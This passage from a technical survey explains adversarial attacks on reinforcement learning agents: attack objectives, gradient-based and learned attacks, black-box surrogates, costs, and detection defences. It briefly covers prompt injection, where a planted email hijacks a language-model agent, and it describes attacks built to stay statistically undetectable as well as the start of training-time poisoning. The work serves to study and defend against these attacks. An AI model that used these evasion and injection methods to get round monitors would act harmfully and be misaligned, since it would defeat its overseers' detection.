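The adversaries' objectives are as easy to state for these attacks as for the earlier ones, and all three are return objectives. The Go adversary tries to win, Liu and colleagues' attacker tries to elicit harmful replies or needless refusals, and OpenAI's attacker tries to make the agent carry out a task the attacker chooses. In an exchange of one prompt and one reply, the reply is the whole episode, so the attacker has no later consequences to plan for.

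The attacker's knowledge also remains useful for classifying these methods, although access to parameters is too coarse a measure of it. OpenAI's attacker reads the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In Liu and colleagues' game, the two roles share every parameter, but each sees only what the other writes publicly. The methods also differ clearly in their training schedules. Tseng and colleagues alternate between training the two sides, Liu and colleagues train both at once, and OpenAI retrains its agent as new attacks appear.

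Classifying attacks by the element they perturb only partly works for language models. In prompt injection, the agent has a clean return, because it can be tested on the same inbox with and without the planted email. The email is actually in the inbox, so it changes the state, and it does harm through the agent's decision, like a sticker on a stop sign. But an attacker who writes the entire prompt perturbs nothing, because there is no original prompt to alter.

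A norm that counts altered words does not measure the size of an attack on a language model, because one added "not" can reverse an instruction while a complete rewording can leave its meaning unchanged. Liu and colleagues instead reward the attacker for keeping the intent of the original request. Even so, an attacker trained against a fixed model kept the intent only about 60% of the time. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness in Go by the compute needed to train a winning adversary, by how much extra search helps the program, and by whether a human would make the same blunder.

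Cooperative games need a further restriction on the adversary, because a partner can ruin the result by refusing to play. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an ordinary adversary collected no coins, and every agent it played with scored zero. The paper's method rules out such sabotage by restricting the adversary to rational play. It found a more informative failure, in which an agent that expected its partner to move around it clockwise scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner that didn't. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that even one team member acting at random can make a cooperative team fail far more often, so a low score doesn't by itself show that an attacker misled anyone.

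## The adversary's objective: a changed decision or a lower return

Game opponents have a return objective, which is to lower the agent's return. Many observation attacks instead have a divergence objective, which is to change the agent's current decision as much as possible, even if the new decision is no worse. Either objective can be untargeted, where any change or loss counts as success, or targeted, where the adversary wants a particular action or outcome.

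### Four formulas

Let $x$ be the true observation, $x'$ the observation that an adversary $\xi$ shows the agent, and $D$ a measure of the difference between two sets of action probabilities. For observation attacks, the definitions of Schott and colleagues then become:

| Objective | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | $\max_\xi \mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi(\cdot \mid x), \pi(\cdot \mid x'))\big]$ | $\min_\xi \mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x), \pi(\cdot \mid x'))\big]$ |
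| Return | $\min_\xi \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$ | $\max_\xi \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^\xi_t\big]$ |

The divergence formulas average over the states $s$ that the agent visits. The target $\pi^\dagger$ is the behaviour the adversary wants, which may be as simple as "always brake". The adversary designs the reward $r^\xi$, for instance 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Two measures of difference are common. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. With only two actions, it equals the absolute change in either action's probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages $\log\big(\pi(a \mid x)/\pi(a \mid x')\big)$ over the actions of the undisturbed agent and has no upper limit.

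Setting $r^\xi = -r$ turns the targeted return objective into the untargeted one. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the general form, in which the attacker maximises its own expected reward. It shows that the attacker then faces an ordinary decision process, whether it manipulates states, observations, actions or rewards. Standard reinforcement learning methods can therefore search for either an attack that causes a crash or one that lowers the score.

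### A large change that costs nothing

Suppose a delivery robot first chooses between two equally good routes. Later it must turn away from a staircase, where the wrong action lowers its return by 10 points.

| Decision | Probability of the usual action, undisturbed | Under attack | Total variation | KL divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.65 | 0 |
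| Staircase | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 3.9 |

The attack at the staircase raises the probability of the wrong action from 0.01 to 0.40, so the expected loss is 0.39 × 10 = 3.9. An adversary that can disturb only one decision attacks the choice of route if it has a divergence objective, and the robot loses nothing. If it has a return objective, it attacks at the staircase.

The problem remains even when the adversary can disturb every step, because it still has to pick one false observation per step. If both routes and the staircase start from the same junction, one false observation may make the robot swap routes, while another makes it more likely to take the stairs. The divergence objective can again score the harmless swap higher.

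The two objectives do agree when the change in the agent's decisions is very small. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* proves that the worst observation attack lowers the return by at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{TV}\big]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation that the attack causes. This corrects the constant in a bound that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. The correction is slight: at $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor multiplying $r_{\max}$ rises from 19,802 to 20,000.

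If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return at this discount factor lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the average total variation is below 0.01. An agent whose decisions hardly change loses little return, but a large change in decisions is a poor guide to how much it loses, so the divergence is more useful for a defender to minimise than for an attacker to maximise.

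### Maximal action difference and Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues designed one attack for each objective, both for agents with continuous actions such as motor forces. Their maximal action difference attack, MAD, has the untargeted divergence objective. A PPO agent usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is the same for every observation, maximising the KL divergence means maximising

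$$\big(\mu(x)-\mu(x')\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(x)-\mu(x')\big)$$

This is the squared shift in the average action, with more weight on motors whose commands the policy varies little. Gradient steps can't start from $x$ because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. MAD therefore adds random noise to its gradient steps and keeps the result within the perturbation limit.

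The Robust Sarsa attack estimates what a changed action would cost:

1. The attacker records the agent's runs, noting each state, action, reward, next state and next action.
2. It trains a network so that $Q(s,a)$ matches $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ for the agent's fixed policy.
3. During this training, it penalises the network if a slight change in the action changes $Q$ sharply.
4. At each step of the attack, it uses gradients to search for the observation $x'$ that makes $Q(s, \pi(x'))$ as low as possible.

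The penalty in step 3 makes the attack "robust". Without it, $Q$ may have false low points, and the gradient can lead the attacker to actions that do little damage. In step 4, the first argument of $Q$ remains the true state $s$, so the false observation affects the value only through the action it causes. An earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues used the false observation in both places. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

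Robust Sarsa still only partly looks ahead, because its $Q$ values assume that nobody disturbs the agent after the current step. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where, without an attack, the road returns 8 and the cliff path returns 10. An adversary cannot affect the agent on the road, but on the path it can cause a fall that lowers the return to −20. Robust Sarsa pushes the agent towards the road, since 8 is less than 10. An adversary that plans ahead leaves the agent alone at the fork and attacks on the cliff path.

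### Attacks that plan ahead

The enchanting attack, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, lures the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. The attacker trains a model to predict future states and uses it to find actions that lead towards the chosen state. It then alters the agent's observations with a gradient attack so that the agent takes those actions. The plan can fail if the model predicts badly, or if no altered observation within the perturbation limit produces the required action.

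*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* replaces the prediction model with trial and error. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns:

1. The adversary's network reads the true state and outputs a change to it.
2. The attack clips the changed state to the perturbation limit and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the adversary receives the negative of its reward.
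4. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the adversary's network.

This adversary can learn to wait at the fork, because its reward includes the later fall. "Optimal" describes the exact solution of the adversary's decision problem, which a trained network only approximates. The paper also tests the idea on a small grid, where the agent's policy is an exact table rather than a neural network. An adversary that could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. Planned attacks can therefore exploit a policy that contains no network errors.

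Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, point out that this method becomes impractical for images, since the adversary must learn a change for every pixel. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so learning which action to induce is a much smaller problem. Their attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), divides the work between two parts:

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, reads the state and chooses a target action. If the agent's policy is random, it chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities.
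2. The actor, which needs no training of its own, uses the agent's gradients to find the false observation that moves the agent furthest towards the target.
3. The agent acts on that observation.
4. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns from it.

For continuous actions, the actor makes the distance between $\pi(x')$ and the director's target as small as it can.

The director doesn't have to learn how far to move the agent's action probabilities. If the agent's behaviour in all other states stays the same, moving the probabilities in one state along a straight line keeps raising the return, keeps lowering it or has no effect. The lowest return is therefore at one end of the permitted range. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director and a perfect actor together form a worst-case adversary. In practice, the actor relies on gradients and can miss the furthest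 point.

PA-AD and the enchanting attack both select an action by planning, then induce it with a targeted divergence attack. Schott and colleagues nevertheless list the enchanting attack under divergence and PA-AD under return. Classifying both by how they select the action would be more consistent. PA-AD would then have an untargeted return objective, and the enchanting attack would have a targeted one, with the adversary rewarded when the agent reaches the chosen state.

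### Results against the same agents

Sun and colleagues compared four of these attacks on simulated robots. In the table, "ordinary" agents were trained with standard PPO, and "penalised" agents were trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changed decisions. The limits use the $L_\infty$ norm on normalised features, and each return is an average over 50 episodes. The comparison doesn't include the enchanting attack.

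| Environment and agent | Limit ε | Clean return | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Hopper, penalised | 0.075 | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d, penalised | 0.05 | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
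| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah, penalised | 0.15 | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant, ordinary | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant, penalised | 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

Attacks with a return objective did more damage than MAD in every row except penalised Walker2d, where MAD slightly outdid Robust Sarsa. On ordinary Walker2d, MAD was barely stronger than random noise. Zhang and colleagues had found an even wider gap between MAD and Robust Sarsa with another PPO agent on that task. MAD lowered the agent's return only from 4,620 to 4,469, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 914.

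The penalised Ant agent shows that testing with MAD alone can be misleading. Its average return under MAD was higher than its clean return, although the difference is within the variation between episodes. PA-AD, with the same limit, drove the return below zero. The penalty made the agent's decisions less sensitive to false observations, but PA-AD could still find changes to those decisions that greatly lowered the return.

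PA-AD was the strongest attack in seven of the eight rows. In the other, the learned adversary did better against the ordinary HalfCheetah agent. Both methods would find the worst case if they solved their decision problems exactly, so the difference must come from imperfect training or from the actor not reaching the furthest point.

The learned adversary did much worse on images. Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN agent playing Pong, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.0002 on pixels between 0 and 1, about a twentieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The learned adversary, trained for the same number of steps, left it at 20. MAD lowered it to 15, and Huang and colleagues' objective of making the agent's preferred action less likely lowered it to −10. An attacker may therefore do more damage with a simple objective it can optimise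 well than by trying to minimise the return and optimising poorly.

### Actor-based and critic-based attacks

A PPO agent has an actor network, which stores the policy (and is unrelated to the actor in PA-AD), and a critic network, which estimates the state value $V$. Schott and colleagues describe four attacks from 2022 that take one gradient from either network and use it to change either the observation or the real state. In actor-based attacks the adversary tries to change the decision, and in critic-based attacks it tries to lower $V$.

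| Network | Applied to the observation | Applied to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agent chooses an action for a situation that does not exist | The agent chooses a different action, which may suit the new situation |
| Critic | The estimated value falls, but the real situation is unchanged | The real situation becomes worse, if the estimate is accurate |

Zhang and colleagues identified a flaw in using the critic on observations. $V(x')$ is the value of being in the false situation, but the attacker needs the value of taking the action $\pi(x')$ in the true one. For example, an attack on a car driving along a cliff can lower $V$ by making the car appear closer to the edge than it is. The car then steers away from the edge, which does no harm if there is room on the other side.

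Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the flaw matters. They minimised $V(x')$ against PPO agents, with these results:

| Environment | Clean return | Attack on $V(x')$ | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,799 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,495 | 1,036 |

The same gradient makes more sense in a state attack, because the car really moves closer to the edge. If the attacker moves the car after it has chosen an action but before the action takes effect, $V$ is still only approximate, because the car carries out one action meant for its old position.

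Changing the state with the actor's gradient has the opposite problem, because it can change the agent's decision while its behaviour stays correct. If an attacker shifts a car slightly to the left, for example, the car steers right, as it should. Schott and colleagues report that such attacks usually produce oscillations, such as alternating left and right turns, without much effect on the agent's overall behaviour. They expect the critic-based version to be more effective in the long term. They regard the two as complementary for adversarial training, since the actor-based attack teaches the agent to avoid states where a small change flips its decision, and the critic-based attack teaches it to avoid states from which it can't recover.

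Both state attacks also work only if each input they change corresponds to something the attacker can change in the simulator. The distance to another car does, because the attacker can move that car, but a single camera pixel usually doesn't.

### Imposing a chosen behaviour

An attacker who wants a particular outcome must first describe it. The simplest description is a place. Env-Search, a dynamics attack that Schott and colleagues describe, rewards its adversary for bringing the agent close to a target state:

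$$r^\xi_t = \frac{1}{\lVert s_t - s_{\text{target}} \rVert}$$

*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions. A trained adversary alters the agent's commands to lead it to the adversary's goal, and the attack works even if the adversary observes only those commands. Agents that often gave commands at the limits of the permitted range were naturally harder to steer. Such commands leave the adversary less room to add to them, but they also make control jerky, and the paper doesn't present them as an ideal defence.

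Some behaviours are easier to demonstrate than to express as a target state. Yamabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior-Targeted Attack on Reinforcement Learning with Limited Access to Victim’s Policy*, use imitation learning for this purpose. Their behaviour imitation attack follows a known method, generative adversarial imitation learning:

1. The attacker collects examples of the behaviour it wants, as pairs of states and actions.
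2. The adversary alters the agent's observations, and the attacker records the pairs that result.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these pairs from the examples.
4. The adversary receives more reward when the discriminator mistakes the agent's behaviour for the examples.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, training both networks.

The adversary tries to make each state and action occur together as often in the agent's behavior as in the examples. Under a targeted divergence objective, by contrast, it tries to make the agent copy the right action in its current state. If the examples show a car leaving at a certain exit, a car that drives perfectly along the wrong road matches them badly. The adversary has to get the car onto the right road first, so it needs to plan. The adversary doesn't need the agent's parameters, and the attacker doesn't have to design a reward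 for each environment.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, a fuller account of this work, Yamabe and colleagues also prove that a policy's sensitivity to changed observations matters most early in an episode, because a wrong action there affects every state that follows. Their defence therefore penalises sensitivity more heavily at the start.

*RAT* is designed for cases where an attacker can recognise the desired behaviour but has no examples of it. People state which behaviours they prefer, and the method uses these preferences to train an "intention policy" that carries out the attacker's aim. At the same time, an adversary learns to steer the agent towards that policy. The target can therefore change during training, unlike a fixed set of examples.

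### When a lower return is the wrong measure

A return objective measures harm only as well as the reward function does. *RAT* argues that rewards are usually too generic to capture complex safety requirements, so an attacker who aims to lower them can miss dangerous behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per minute, so a normal ten-minute trip returns 90. One attack keeps the robot in its depot, so it earns nothing and the parcel is late. Another sends it through a hospital ward, which adds one minute and lowers the return to 89. The first attack is much worse when measured by return, and an agent vulnerable only to the second looks almost perfectly robust. If the ward is a shortcut, the second attack raises the return, and an adversary trained to lower the return would steer the robot away from the patients.

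The robot results above have a similar limitation. HalfCheetah's reward mainly measures forward speed, so running backwards scores below zero and standing still scores about zero. A fall could damage a real robot more than running backwards would, yet it might lower the score less.

The return is a better measure if the reward function puts a high enough price on the event in question. Suppose the agent can earn at most $M$ without a crash, and a crash lowers the return by at least $C$. If the agent's expected return is at least $L$ under every permitted attack, then

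$$P(\text{crash}) \le \frac{M - L}{C}$$

With $M = 100$ and $L = 90$, a crash that lowers the return by 1,000 can have a probability of at most 1%. If a crash lowers the return by only 50, the same guaranteed return allows a probability of up to 20%. The guaranteed return does not limit the probability of an event that leaves the return unchanged, such as entering the hospital ward.

A designer worried about one specific event can instead train an adversary to cause it, with $r^\xi = 1$ when it happens and 0 otherwise. This measures the danger directly, but it requires a separate adversary for each event, and the designer has to think of each event first.

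## What the adversary knows, how it computes, and what it costs

Two attackers who both want a self-driving car to crash may differ in what they know and can compute. One might have a copy of the car's neural network and be able to compute how each pixel affects the steering, while the other can only watch the car from the roadside.

### Degrees of access

Schott and colleagues define white-box access broadly, as complete knowledge of the agent's architecture, parameters and training data. Black-box access then covers everyone else, including attackers with very unequal information:

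| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The parameters | Compute exact gradients |
| The agent's action probabilities or values for any observation the attacker submits | Estimate gradients, because the numbers show whether a small change brings a mistake closer |
| Only the chosen action for any observation the attacker submits | Search for the point where the action flips |
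| Only recordings of past behaviour | Train a copy of the agent |
| Only the training environment | Train a separate agent and test attacks on it |

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) distinguishes the second row from the third, and notes that queries to a commercial system usually cost money, so attackers try to use few. The last row comes from Huang and colleagues, whose black-box attackers had access to the simulator but didn't know the agent's random starting weights, and sometimes didn't know its learning algorithm.

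A paper's label doesn't always make clear which row its attack belongs in. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attack as black-box, but the attack trains a copy of the agent on the agent's value for every action. Someone watching the agent play would see only the action it took.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. An Atari agent usually acts on the last four frames, so a gradient attack on the whole input has to change three frames the agent has already stored. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) rules this out with its "read-only" setting, in which the adversary can change what the agent perceives but not its internal record.

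More information doesn't always help an adversary that has to learn. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adversaries that saw only the agent's actions were significantly more effective than those that also saw its state. A perfect learner could ignore the extra input, so the result reflects the difficulty of training.

### Access before and during the attack

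An attacker may need the parameters only while preparing, or only while attacking.

| Method | Needed to prepare | Needed at each attacked step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Nothing | Parameters |
| Query-based search | Nothing | Answers to many queries |
| Learned adversary | Many episodes with the agent | The current observation or state |
| Adversarial transformer network (ATN) | Parameters and many episodes | The current observation |
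| PA-AD | Parameters and many episodes | Parameters and the current state |
| Precomputed disturbance | Parameters and recorded observations | Nothing |

ATN trains an attacking network by passing gradients back through the agent's network into the attacker's. Once trained, the attacking network no longer needs the agent's weights. Schott and colleagues describe ATN as white-box in training and black-box in use, but their summary table allows only one label and lists it as white-box. A defender needs both labels, because an attacker who once had the weights can keep attacking after losing access to them, at least until the agent changes.

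An adversary can also prepare by observation alone. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary first eavesdrops on the agent and learns how the system behaves. It then intercepts the agent's feedback and replaces it with a false signal.

### Direct optimisation without gradients

Direct optimisation solves a new search problem at every attacked step. With the parameters, the attacker can follow the gradient. Without them, it can estimate each component of the gradient from two queries:

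$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, $e_i$ selects input $i$, and $h$ is a small step. Estimating one gradient this way takes 56,448 queries for an Atari input of 28,224 values. Practical methods reduce this to hundreds or thousands by probing random directions or whole regions of the image. The fractional state attack, which uses a genetic algorithm, saves further queries by starting each search from the best disturbances for the previous frame.

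A learned adversary searches for disturbances in advance, then runs its own network once per step during the attack. *SEBA* (2025) combines a learned generator of disturbances with a learned model of the environment. It needs no access to the agent's gradients or parameters and uses fewer queries than the black-box methods it was compared with.

### Surrogates

An attacker without the parameters can still use gradients by building a surrogate, a copy that stands in for the agent:

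1. The attacker collects observations and the agent's responses to them.
2. It trains its own network to respond in the same way.
3. It computes a gradient attack on that network.
4. It shows the disturbed observation to the real agent.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) does this for teams of agents, training its copies by generative adversarial imitation learning. Robust Sarsa requires the parameters of the agent's policy or a copy of the policy, because its final gradient search passes through the policy. Schott and colleagues count it among the ways to attack without the parameters, since it learns the agent's action values from recordings alone.

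The disturbance may fail on the real agent even if the copy usually picks the same actions. According to *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happens because the copy's gradients don't match how the real agent makes decisions and because the disturbance exploits quirks of the copy.

Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested disturbances on robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. On a task called Can, a plain imitation policy succeeded 72% of the time under random noise, but only 1% of the time under a disturbance computed on a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise. A disturbance computed on the plain policy was less effective against the diffusion policy, which still succeeded 31% of the time. On an easier task, Lift, almost no disturbance had much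 effect on either policy. If an attack computed on one surrogate fails against an agent, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe from attacks computed on other surrogates.

### Disturbances computed in advance

CopyCAT removes almost all computation from the attack itself. For each action $a$, the attacker uses a set $D$ of recorded observations to find a single disturbance that makes the agent likely to choose that action whatever it sees:

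$$\delta_a = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\pi(a \mid x + \delta)\big]$$

During the attack, an outside policy picks the target action, and the attacker adds the matching disturbance. Schott and colleagues count the computation at this stage as zero, although the attacker still has to run the outside policy.

An attacker who alters observations during play must compute each change before the next frame. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that this left about 16 milliseconds, after the agent's own computation, against a DQN agent playing Pong at 60 frames per second. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds, so 20 such steps would have taken about 26 milliseconds and missed the deadline on that hardware. Adding a precomputed perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds, after 36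 seconds of preparation.

The precomputed disturbances were usually somewhat weaker than FGSM at the same limit, as expected, since they don't adapt to each frame. But the most effective version still cut the return by more than half in every Atari test once the $L_\infty$ limit reached 0.004, about one grey level in an 8-bit image.

### Counting the cost

Schott and colleagues split an attack's cost into a set-up cost and a running cost. Each has three parts: the number of steps, the forward passes per step and the backward passes per step. A forward pass runs a network once to get its output, and a backward pass computes a gradient. The total is

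$$S = T_{\text{init}}\big(N^{\text{init}}_{\text{fwd}}\,c_{\text{fwd}} + N^{\text{init}}_{\text{bwd}}\,c_{\text{bwd}}\big) + T_{\text{exec}}\big(N_{\text{fwd}}\,c_{\text{fwd}} + N_{\text{bwd}}\,c_{\text{bwd}}\big)$$

where $T$ is a number of steps, $N$ a number of passes per step and $c$ the cost of one pass. They take a backward pass to cost about as much as two forward passes, and they count a query as a forward pass.

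If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2, a one-step gradient attack takes 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 units over a 1,000-step episode, and a 20-iteration attack takes 60,000. A learned adversary trained for a million steps, with one forward and one backward pass per step, takes 3 million units to train and then 1,000 per episode.

| Attack | Set-up | Per episode | Total after 100 episodes | Total after 2,000 episodes |
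|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 0 | 3,000 | 0.3 million | 6 million |
| 20-iteration gradient | 0 | 60,000 | 6 million | 120 million |
| Search with 1,000 queries per step | 0 | 1 million | 100 million | 2,000 million |
| Learned adversary | 3 million | 1,000 | 3.1 million | 5 million |
| PA-AD, a million training steps | 6 million | 4,000 | 6.4 million | 14 million |
| Precomputed, from 1,000 gradient computations | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

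The learned adversary uses less total compute than the 20-iteration attack after about 51 episodes (3,000,000 ÷ 59,000). It saves only 2,000 units per episode compared with the one-step attack, so it needs 1,500 episodes to break even. PA-AD never uses less total compute than the one-step attack, so the only reason to choose it is that it does more damage.

These figures leave out the compute needed to simulate a million steps, which can exceed the compute used by the networks. They also assume one update per step. PPO reuses each batch of experience, and ten passes over every batch would raise both break-even points roughly tenfold. If the agent changes, its attacker may have to retrain before it breaks even. This is a particular problem in adversarial training, where the agent changes constantly.

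### Choosing when to attack

A perturbation limit restricts the size of each disturbance but not how many there are. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a limit $\Gamma$ on the number of attacked steps. In an episode of $L$ steps, there are $2^L$ ways to choose which to attack, so they used a rule of thumb. The adversary attacks when the agent has a strong preference:

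$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ge \beta$$

In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far from the paddle, and a well-trained agent has no strong preference among moves at that point. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

The rule requires one forward pass at every step, plus the attack itself at the chosen steps. When it chooses 25% of steps, the 20-iteration attack uses 1,000 + 15,000 = 16,000 units of computation per episode instead of 60,000.

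An agent can strongly prefer one action even when the choice barely affects its reward. The delivery robot in the earlier example takes its usual route with probability 0.95, although both routes are equally good, so $c$ is 0.90 there, compared with 0.98 at the staircase. With any threshold up to 0.90, the adversary would waste an attack on the choice of route. For DQN agents, Lin and colleagues compute the preference from action values instead, so $c$ would be zero for two equally good routes if the agent's estimates were accurate.

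Later methods use other criteria to choose when to attack. Kos and Song's method attacks when the agent's value estimate is high. The critical point attack predicts future states and the agent's actions, estimates the damage of each possible plan, and picks the most damaging one. Adversaries with the same ε differ in strength if they attack at different frequencies, so any description of an attack should include the number of attacked steps.

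### How noticeable the attack is

Lin and colleagues also wanted fewer attacks because each one is a chance of being caught. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned that concern into a limit of its own. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes and does in a normal episode, and $P_\xi$ the distribution under adversary $\xi$. The adversary minimises the return subject to

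$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\xi) \le \epsilon$$

This $\epsilon$ limits the statistical evidence of an attack rather than the size of a disturbance. When $\epsilon$ is zero, no test based on the agent's observations and actions can detect the attack better than guessing would.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent faces situation A with probability 1/3 and situation B with probability 2/3. It sees a label and earns 1 for the action that suits the true situation.

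| Adversary | How often label A appears | Return if the agent trusts the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always swaps the label | 2/3 | 0 |
| Always swaps it in A, and half the time in B | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The third adversary does less damage than it could so that the agent can't detect it, provided the agent doesn't see its own true rewards. The agent can still limit the harm by ignoring the labels and always choosing the action for B, which would earn it 2/3.

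The second adversary has a divergence of about 0.23 per episode. One episode gives the agent almost no evidence of the attack, but divergence adds up over independent episodes. After 100 episodes, the agent would have seen label A about 67 times instead of 33. Under any divergence limit above zero, an attack can therefore stay hidden only for a while.

A small disturbance can be easier to detect than a large one. If an adversary shifts a pole's reported angle slightly at each step, the readings may stop obeying the laws of motion. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' undetectable attacks, the adversary picks a false starting position and simulates normal motion from there, so the agent sees a consistent history of something that isn't happening. The adversary needs an accurate model of the environment to do this.

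### Detection as a defence

A detector looks for signs of an abnormal episode. The frame-prediction defence described earlier checks what the agent sees, while AD³, which Tekgul and colleagues introduced, checks the agent's actions. In a normal game, the probability of each action given the previous one is much the same from episode to episode, and attacks disturb that pattern. The detector can add up evidence of an attack over several steps and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

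An agent that detects a suspicious observation can skip it if it doesn't have to act at every step. It can also clean the observation, as in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), where a network trained on data from two attacks also helped against two others. A self-driving car could slow down and hand control to its driver.

Detection fails in several situations:

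- The attack keeps the statistics normal. Franzmeyer and colleagues' detector caught earlier attacks almost every time and theirs rarely.
- The detector's reference is corrupted. Predicting the next frame from earlier ones worked poorly against some precomputed disturbances, probably because they had altered the earlier frames too.
- The harm comes first. One wrong action at a cliff edge leaves no time to collect evidence.
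- The attacker knows the detector and searches for disturbances that pass it.

False alarms limit how useful detection is. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned their detector to a false-positive rate of 3%. If one episode in 1,000 is under attack, a detector with that rate raises about 30 false alarms for each real attack, even if it misses none. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a brief slowdown, but probably not if it triggers an emergency stop on a motorway.

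### Are white-box tests realistic?

Critics of white-box tests object that real attackers rarely have the agent's parameters. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* calls the assumption that they do unrealistic. Tekgul and colleagues also call earlier white-box attacks unrealistic, but they assume white-box access themselves. They object instead that some attacks are too slow to use in real time, and that others need to reset the environment or query the agent repeatedly in the same state.

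The usual argument for white-box tests is that they cover the worst case. An attacker with the parameters can do anything an attacker without them can, so if no white-box attack within the limit lowers the return below some level, no black-box attack within it does either. Keeping the parameters secret is also a fragile defence, since attackers can steal them or train a surrogate. And a designer who uses attacks to prepare a robot for worn motors already has the parameters, so it doesn't matter whether a real attacker would have them.

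The reply is correct about white-box access, but a particular white-box attack may be far from the most damaging one. In most of the robot tests, MAD, which uses the agent's gradients, did less damage than adversaries trained without them. *SEBA* likewise reports that its black-box attack caused larger losses than the white-box baselines. An agent that survives a gradient attack may therefore still fail against a black-box attacker, so a designer without a proof of robustness should test against both. If only the white-box attacks succeed, the designer has to judge how likely an attacker is to get the parameters and how much clean return to give up for protection.

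## Attacks during training: corrupted rewards and planted triggers

Most of the attacks described so far target an agent that has finished learning, so the attacker has to interfere each time they want it to fail. A training-time attacker instead corrupts the data, rewards or environment the agent learns from, and the damage stays in the policy after the attack ends.

Adversarial training also disturbs an agent while it learns, and *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) reviews Pinto and colleagues' method under the heading of train-time attacks. In that method, the designer sets limits on the adversary's pushes, and the robot still receives the reward for its real task, so it learns that task under harder conditions. A training-time attacker, by contrast, acts without the designer's knowledge and wants the agent to learn a different task, or the right task with a hidden exception.

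### Whether the reward matters after training

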